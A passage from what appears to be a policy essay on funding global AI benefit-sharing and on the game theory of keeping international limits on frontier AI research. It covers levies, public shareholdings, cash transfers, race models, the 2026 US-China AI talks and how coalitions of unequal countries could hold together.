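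Public ownership of shares in AI companies avoids the problem of defining AI profit. An international trust that owned 1% of companies worth $10 trillion would hold $100 billion in shares. It could spend perhaps 4% of that each year without running down the fund. This would provide $4 billion a year, or about $5 for each person in extreme poverty. If the companies became ten times as valuable, the fund would too.

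But somebody has to give the trust the shares or find $100 billion to buy them. Large public and charitable stakes have precedents. The American government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel in August 2025, and OpenAI's non-profit foundation received about 26% of the company in a restructuring two months later. Poorer countries own none of the shares in either case. A stake would also make the trust's income depend on AI companies' growth, so its members might hesitate to support a ceiling on research that would lower the share price.

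| Scheme | Who pays | Yield in the examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Companies that sign | $8.8 billion a year if one company makes $1 trillion; nothing if ten share it | Voluntary; may never start |
| 1% levy on AI profits | AI companies, through taxes | $10 billion a year | Needs an agreed definition of AI profit and governments willing to send the money abroad |
| Public shares | Companies or governments that provide the shares | $4 billion a year from a 1% stake | Somebody must give up $100 billion first |
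| UN Global Fund | Governments, charities and companies | $1 billion to $3 billion at the start | Depends on donations; no published total of pledges |

### Who could tax the profits

Companies based in the United States earn most of the profit, so the American government is best placed to tax it. Congress could pass a 1% levy without outside permission. It would then have to send the money abroad, but the United States closed its main aid agency in 2025. China could tax its own developers, but many of them give their models away and earn little from them.

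A poor country can rarely tax a foreign AI company's profits directly, because most tax treaties allow this only if the company has an office or other permanent base there. A developer in California can sell to every clinic in Kenya without one. Kenya has responded with a tax on foreign digital companies that treats 10% of their Kenyan sales as profit and takes 30% of that, which comes to 3% of sales. If a clinic's subscription costs $1,000 a year, Kenya gets $30. The supplier may add this to the price, in which case the clinic pays the tax.

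Governments have tried to agree on a plan, negotiated at the OECD, under which the largest multinational companies would have paid some tax in the countries where their customers live. The tax would have applied to a quarter of each company's profit above 10% of sales. Suppose an AI company made $40 billion in profit on $100 billion of sales. Its profit above 10% of sales would be $30 billion, and a quarter of that, $7.5 billion, would become taxable in its customers' countries. A country with 0.1% of the sales could tax $7.5 million, and at a 30% rate it would collect $2.25 million.

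This would help India much more than Malawi, because India is a large market. A formula based on sales gives the most money to countries that already use the technology, whereas one based on poverty would give them the least. The plan also couldn't take effect without the United States, and President Trump withdrew American support in January 2025. Canada dropped its digital tax that June, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A smaller country could expect at least as much pressure.

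UN members are negotiating a new tax convention, which they aim to finish in 2027. The United States walked out of those talks too. The convention could still help other countries share information and coordinate taxes on sales, and a group of large buyers would be harder to threaten than Kenya alone. But it can't compel an American company to share profits that only the American government can tax.

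### From a treasury to a household

Money transferred to a country doesn't necessarily reach the poor people it was meant for. If recipient governments divided $10 billion evenly among the roughly 5 billion people in the Global South, each person would get $2. Concentrating the money on the poorest would give each of them about $12, but governments would have to identify them and know how to pay them.

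Some money would also disappear. *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid* (Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers, 2022) compared World Bank payments to 22 highly aid-dependent countries with deposits in foreign bank accounts. When aid arrived, deposits in offshore havens rose by about 7.5% of its value. The researchers couldn't see who owned the accounts, and most of the aid evidently went elsewhere. If an AI levy of $10 billion a year leaked at the same rate, it would lose $750 million annually.

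Direct cash payments avoid some of this. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied a charity that gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 poor households in rural Kenya. Families who received money spent more, their neighbours earned more from selling to them, and prices hardly rose. The researchers estimated that each dollar added about $2.50 to the local economy. A $10 billion levy could pay for ten million such grants a year, before administrative costs. With five people to a household, the grants would reach everyone now in extreme poverty in about 16 years.

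AI can help find those households. During the pandemic, Togo used mobile-phone records and satellite images to decide which people in its poorest areas should get emergency payments. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) found that this method missed fewer poor people than choosing recipients by district or occupation would have. It still missed many, including people without phones.

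Governments can also redistribute the gains. Che and colleagues find that redistribution eases the inequality that AI creates within countries but reduces efficiency, by an amount that depends on a country's finances and the age of its population. Many low-income countries collect less than 15% of GDP in tax, so their governments have little to redistribute even if local firms profit from AI.

The people who lose work to AI may not be the ones a poverty programme reaches. A call-centre agent in Manila earns far more than $3 a day. If she loses her job, neither a payment to the extremely poor nor a cheaper chatbot will replace her salary. She would need unemployment insurance, retraining and an employer who is hiring, and very few of the international schemes set aside money for any of these.

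## When a coalition of unequal countries holds together

Whether the money comes from a levy, a fund or a trust, states have to keep paying it and keep accepting the limits it pays for. No court or police force can make them do either, so an agreement between governments lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no member would do better by leaving. Economists have studied such agreements mostly for pollution, and their main result is discouraging.

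### Why so few countries sign when so much is at stake

Scott Barrett, an American economist, set out the theory in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). In a simplified version, each of 100 identical countries can spend 10 on a cleaner power station that is worth 4 to every country, including itself. No country will do this alone, because it would pay 10 and get back 4. If three countries act together, each gets back 12, for a net gain of 2.

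If one of the three members left, the other two would stop, because each would receive 8 but give up 10. None of the three therefore leaves. A fourth country would gain a net 6 by joining, but it already gets 12 by staying out, without giving anything up. The agreement therefore stops at three members, although each country would gain a net 390 if all 100 took part.

If the benefit to each country is only 0.3, it takes 34 members to make the spending worthwhile, so 34 sign. Each of them gains just 0.2, and even full cooperation would be worth only 20 to each country. In this model, large agreements form only when they achieve little.

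The size of a stable coalition depends on the model's assumptions. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* confirms that the basic model allows no more than three signatories, then adds trade in fuel and consumer goods. If members can also commit to their policies before other countries do, the agreement can be much larger, but the extra members don't bring stronger cuts in emissions.

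A limit on frontier research differs from a limit on pollution because countries' contributions are so unequal. Most frontier training would stop if the United States and China promised not to train frontier models, while the same promise from Malawi and 50 similar countries would change almost nothing. An agreement among the three countries that do the most frontier training might be nearly enough at first.

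But one defector can do far more damage to an AI agreement than to a climate agreement. A country that keeps burning coal cancels only part of what the others achieve, whereas a single uncontrolled AI system could cancel all of it. Abungu and colleagues quote Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who wrote in 2023 that AI governance is "only as good as the worst governed country, company, or technology". The agreement therefore has to include every country able to host a dangerous training run.

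### Why rivals race, and when they stop

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, explain why rivals might take risks that none of them wants. Each team in their model chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and more safety slows the team down. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins, and the probability that its system causes a disaster is one minus its safety level.

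Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and consider losing the race as bad as a disaster. If the leader is 0.2 ahead, the runner-up drops all precautions, and the leader can still win with a safety level of at most 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.8, the chance of disaster would be 20%.

This supports the view that a large lead leaves more time for safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also supports it, though people in a laboratory game have much less to lose than governments do.

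Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous, because teams cut more corners when they know the race is close. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) study this problem further in races where rivals are unsure how capable the others are.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, each team chooses once and can't respond to what the others do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and decide when to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the danger eventually becomes great enough that both stop, because each knows the other will follow. If each finds out slowly, both may race until disaster is certain.

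Trust also matters, because a firm has no reason to stop first if it thinks its rival would probably never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, either both firms stop at once or neither ever does. Better monitoring can then make things worse for a while, because each firm would rather wait until it sees the other stop. Knowing that a rival is close behind may therefore encourage racing, while being able to see that the rival has stopped usually helps end the race.

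Stopping need not be permanent. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can slow down until safety research catches up, then speed up again. Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, while keeping pace with safety research would raise them by 5%. Joint racing is then worse for both firms if it carries a steady risk of disaster above 5% a year. Each may still race because it expects the other to, and mutual racing stops being stable only at an even higher risk.

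The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis care only about their own profits, so a government that also valued its citizens' lives should accept less risk. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. They find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. A joint limit would therefore have to cover the models that companies use internally.

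### Two developer countries

A simple game shows how much countries must value the future to keep holding back. In each period, two developer countries choose whether to race or hold back. If only one races, it gets 100 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 60, and if both race, each gets 20. In a single period, a country gets more by racing whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 20.

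If the game repeats, each country can threaten to race forever once the other has broken the agreement. Let *w* be the weight that a government gives to the next period compared with this one. Holding back forever is worth

60 + 60w + 60w² + … = 60 / (1 − w)

and breaking the agreement is worth 100 now and 20 in every later period:

100 + 20w / (1 − w)

Holding back is at least as good as breaking the agreement if *w* is at least (100 − 60) / (100 − 20), or 0.5. A government that cares at least half as much about the next period as about this one will keep the agreement.

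Sharing technology makes this harder at first. If transfers to poorer countries reduce each developer country's payoff by 10 per period while the agreement lasts, holding back yields only 50 and the weight has to reach 0.625. If racing alone then yields 200, perhaps because a stronger model could bring military superiority, the weight has to reach 0.83.

All of this assumes that the betrayed country can retaliate. If one period of racing gave the cheat a lead that nobody could ever close, the cheat would get 100 in every period, and no weight on the future would make holding back for 50 or 60 worthwhile. With transfers, even a 20% chance of such a lead raises the required weight on the future from 0.625 to 0.78, and at 37.5% no government that discounts the future at all would hold back.

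This is a strong argument for agreeing on limits before AI can do most AI research, because after that a small lead might grow very quickly. But a decisive lead is worth much less if the winner can't control what it has built. A government that saw an even chance of losing everything would value that lead at about 50, no more than it would value restraint with transfers.

Transfers can repay their cost by making compute havens less likely. Suppose holding back is worth 60 to each developer country if no haven opens, and 40 less if one does. Without transfers, the chance of a haven is 50%, so holding back is worth 60 − 20 = 40 on average. If transfers cost each developer country 10 and cut that chance to 10%, holding back is worth 60 − 10 − 4 = 46. Each developer country gains 6, which makes the agreement easier to keep.

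| Situation | Both hold back | Racing alone | Weight needed on the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfers, no havens | 60 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Transfers cost each country 10 | 50 | 100 | 0.625 |
| Transfers, and a larger prize for racing alone | 50 | 200 | 0.83 |
| Transfers, and a 20% chance of a decisive lead | 50 | 100 | 0.78 |
| No transfers, and a 50% chance of a haven | 40 | 100 | 0.75 |
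| Transfers that cut the chance of a haven to 10% | 46 | 100 | 0.675 |

The calculation works only for countries that could become havens. If a country started with a 10% chance of becoming one and transfers cut that to 2%, the transfers would save 3.2 and cost 10. Washington and Beijing would therefore pay the United Arab Emirates, which has large data centres, long before they paid Malawi. Such payments might encourage other countries to build data centres in order to be paid for not misusing them. Washington and Beijing would also each prefer the other to pay, since closing a haven protects both.

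### A small state with a tempting offer

Suppose a company offers a small state 10 to host a forbidden training run. If the state accepts, it loses the AI access it gets through the agreement, worth 6, and extra safety worth 1. It also faces an expected penalty of 4, which is the harm from trade sanctions, for example, multiplied by the chance of detection. The state would lose 6 + 1 + 4 = 11 to gain 10, so it refuses.

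That narrow margin disappears if the state doubts that the promised access will arrive. If the chance is only even, the access is worth 3 and complying is worth 8, so the state takes the money. With these numbers, the state complies only if the chance of delivery is at least five in six. A cautious finance minister might well put the chance lower than that after the sudden suspension of two American models in June 2026.

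The developer countries could respond by making delivery more reliable or by raising the penalty. A penalty of 7 would restore the total to 11 even if access remained unreliable. Raising the penalty requires less of the developer countries than improving delivery, but it turns the exchange into the coercion that its critics fear.

Open-weight models also reduce the value of complying. If the state could download models worth 4 anyway, membership would add only 2, and complying would be worth 7. A company that expected to earn billions from a forbidden model could offer far more than 10. No realistic gift of AI services would be worth more than that, so an agreement would still have to control who can buy large numbers of chips.

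### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China began formal talks on AI in 2026, but the talks were not about a ceiling. The first took place in September, as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). His proposal left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

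During President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States later that week, the two sides agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) says the next round was to take place in November. On 17 November it still had no separate date. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel, or what either side should do after an alert.

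A warning channel could keep governments from mistaking an accident for an attack. It does much less to reveal cheating, because a government that secretly trained a forbidden model wouldn't report it.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But they agreed that neither should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement is worthwhile, but outsiders would find it very hard to check, and it concerns the use of AI rather than the training of stronger systems.

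The two countries may agree on more than their speeches suggest. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by a Geneva security-policy centre, finds governments worrying about the same four dangers:

- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- biological and chemical weapons
- mass manipulation
- loss of control over autonomous systems.

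The piece also describes growing support for testing models before release, reporting serious incidents within about 72 hours, and paying special attention to models trained with more than 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. That threshold is 100 to 1,000 times higher than the ceiling in the draft treaty to halt frontier research, and crossing it would trigger scrutiny rather than a ban. Still, common definitions and tests would make a later limit easier to write.

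The larger obstacle is the value Washington places on racing. Trump has resisted calls to slow down because he thinks slowing down would help China catch up, and Bessent says American companies need to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that expects to win may not accept that the race is worth only 20 to it when both sides race. If it expects 70, an agreement worth 60 is unattractive, however much it cares about the future and however well inspectors can check compliance. To find the agreement attractive, it would have to become less confident of winning or more worried about losing control.

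Linking AI to trade could help sustain restraint. If breaking an AI agreement also started a trade war that lowered each side's payoff by 15 per period, the payoff from mutual racing would fall from 20 to 5. The weight on future payoffs needed to sustain restraint with transfers would then drop from 0.625 to 0.53. But a quarrel over tariffs could also end an AI agreement that both sides were keeping. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see new American chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington as threats to the present truce.

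The chip curbs that the Commerce Department announced three days before the Shenzhen meeting extend to data centres in other countries where Chinese customers rent computing power. Washington is in effect trying to stop China from using these data centres without paying the countries that host them. A Malaysian data centre that lost Chinese customers would bear part of the cost of an American policy. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing, meanwhile, is courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

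### Whether companies would comply

The heads of several leading companies say they would slow down if their competitors did. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal. In September, Amodei called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, and more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the American government to back an international effort to build the necessary tools.

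The companies risk little by making these statements, since each statement is conditional on what the other companies do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. That doesn't prove bad faith, because a company that stopped alone would lose customers and might not make the world much safer. Critics also suspect that leading companies want governments to protect them from newcomers. The companies could be sincere and also want this protection. A well-designed limit would have to apply to the leaders' next models as well as to their challengers'.

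Companies would probably need legal protection to act together, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output. They would also need strong reasons to obey the limits. If a forbidden model would earn $20 billion and inspectors have a 50% chance of finding it, a fine has to exceed $40 billion to remove the expected profit. A start-up with $1 billion couldn't pay that, so regulators would have to rely on licences, personal liability for executives and control of AI chips.

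### When governments change

The weight *w* reflects both patience and the chance that the agreement will still exist in the next period. Suppose a government values next year at 95% of this one and thinks there is a 40% chance that the other side will abandon the agreement within four years. That gives the agreement about an 88% chance of surviving each year, so *w* is about 0.84, well above the 0.625 needed for restraint with transfers.

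But if a breach takes three years to detect, each period in the game lasts three years, and the weight falls to 0.84³, or about 0.59. The same two governments would then have a reason to cheat. Fast detection can therefore partly make up for unstable politics.

American elections make that 40% plausible. Trump dropped the Biden administration's plan for worldwide chip controls, and a later president could as easily drop an agreement Trump signed. Senate ratification would offer only partial protection. President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump withdrew from a treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019, both without a vote in Congress. China's leadership changes less often, though its policy can also shift suddenly.

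Recipients can protect themselves by asking for as much as possible in advance, but the developer countries would then have less to withhold if a recipient broke the rules. Regular instalments are a reasonable compromise because each side risks only one instalment at a time. For example, a country might receive some of its chips each year, after an inspection and before the next payment fell due.

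### Minerals, markets, data centres and votes

Poorer countries would get better terms if they had something the developer countries needed. Jahangir and Hendrix report that the Democratic Republic of Congo mentioned cobalt when it linked AI to its minerals at the UN. Congo mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt and has shown that it can use this power. It stopped exporting cobalt in February 2025, and the price more than doubled before quotas replaced the ban in October. But Congo imposed the ban to get a better price, not to get AI. Cobalt is also used mainly in batteries, and much of it is refined in China.

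Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020, and Chinese companies built smelters there to keep their supply. China made the strongest recent use of minerals as leverage when it tightened its controls on rare earths in October 2025. Within weeks, the United States agreed to suspend a rule that had extended its export restrictions to many more Chinese companies. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, so buyers had few alternatives. An African country that exported only ore would have less bargaining power, unless it could process the metal or act with other producers.

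Large markets have also given countries leverage over technology companies. In 2021, India's central bank barred Mastercard from signing up new customers because the company hadn't stored payment data in India, and lifted the ban after Mastercard complied. India's size also attracts generous offers, such as the free year of a paid plan that OpenAI gave Indian users from November 2025. But that offer was a bid for customers, and it gave India neither model weights nor a say in research. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could demand both frontier AI and the means to develop it locally, and could make deals that help other countries as well. There is little sign yet that India has bargained on their behalf.

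The closest example of a working exchange of restraint for technology comes from data centres. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025, the US government approved the sale of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's most advanced chips to G42, and as many to a Saudi company. The Emirates gave up something the US government cared about and received technology that it could have withheld. But the Emirates is a rich country with cheap energy and plenty of capital, and the restraint it accepted concerned China rather than dangerous research.

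Abungu and colleagues suggested in 2023 that poorer countries might also have influence through their workers who rate AI models' answers during training. A shortage of these workers or strict government regulation of their work would affect developers. This influence has probably weakened since then, because developers now depend less on human ratings.

Votes have changed international rules before. A majority can shape the text of an agreement and shame those who ignore it, but it can't make donors pay. In 2001, during the AIDS epidemic in Africa, developing countries won a declaration at the World Trade Organization that patent rules shouldn't prevent governments from protecting public health. In 2022 they won a fund for damage caused by climate change, but by 2025 donors had pledged less than $1 billion to it.

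A southern coalition would also face Barrett's problem. Its strongest members could get good separate deals, which would leave the others with less to bargain with. India, for example, has joined Pax Silica, and the Emirates have obtained chips. Countries with minerals, markets and data centres would do more for the rest if they negotiated together and refused to settle until the poorest were guaranteed a share. They would do this only if they expected a better deal from negotiating together or cared enough about the others to accept a worse one.

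### Starting with a smaller club

Nearly 200 countries won't all agree at once, so a smaller group might start. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts several overlapping institutions, some open to every state and others limited to a few. Scientific advice and benefit-sharing suit wide membership, while some security problems may need a small group that can act quickly. But with several institutions available, a dissatisfied country can choose the one with the least demanding rules.

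Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021) find in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* that an agreement can become large, and grow over time, if its members cooperate only partially. Early AI agreements might therefore do better to start with common tests and incident reports than with a full halt. The risk is that they would attract many members but never progress to strict limits on research, which is roughly what Barrett's theory predicts.

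Whether a club grows depends on what outsiders can get without joining. Suppose membership costs each country 5 a year, and every member adds 0.5 to what each member receives, through shared testing and bulk purchases of AI services. In a club of six, each member would receive 3 and lose 2, so the club would need outside support. The 26 countries that had signed the Finnish and Norwegian call by late September would each receive 13 and gain 8. If an outsider could get half of what members receive, it would get 6.5 for free but gain 8.5 after costs by joining, so the club would grow. If it could get 80%, it would get 10.4 for free and stay out.

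A club without either developer country could still be useful, because its members could test models and negotiate prices together, and refuse to buy models that hadn't passed the tests. A developer would be reluctant to lose the European market, but the club couldn't prevent it from training a stronger model and using it at home.

A club that set a real ceiling would have to begin with the United States and China, then bring in the countries that make chips and host large data centres. The founders could publish the terms of entry at the start and reserve votes for later members, including votes on when to raise or lift the ceiling, so that poorer countries would have a say even if they joined last.

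Universal benefit-sharing would weaken the small state's incentive to comply. If a UN fund gave it AI services whether or not it joined, complying would be worth only 1 + 4 = 5, less than the company's offer of 10. But withholding medical software from states that don't join would violate the right to benefit that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend.

The club could avoid most of this conflict by making only large quantities of advanced chips conditional on membership. Medical tools, language data, teaching and small models would go to every country, because none of them would help much with a forbidden training run. A clinic could then keep its triage assistant whether or not its country joined, but a government that wanted several thousand chips would have to let inspectors check how the chips were used.
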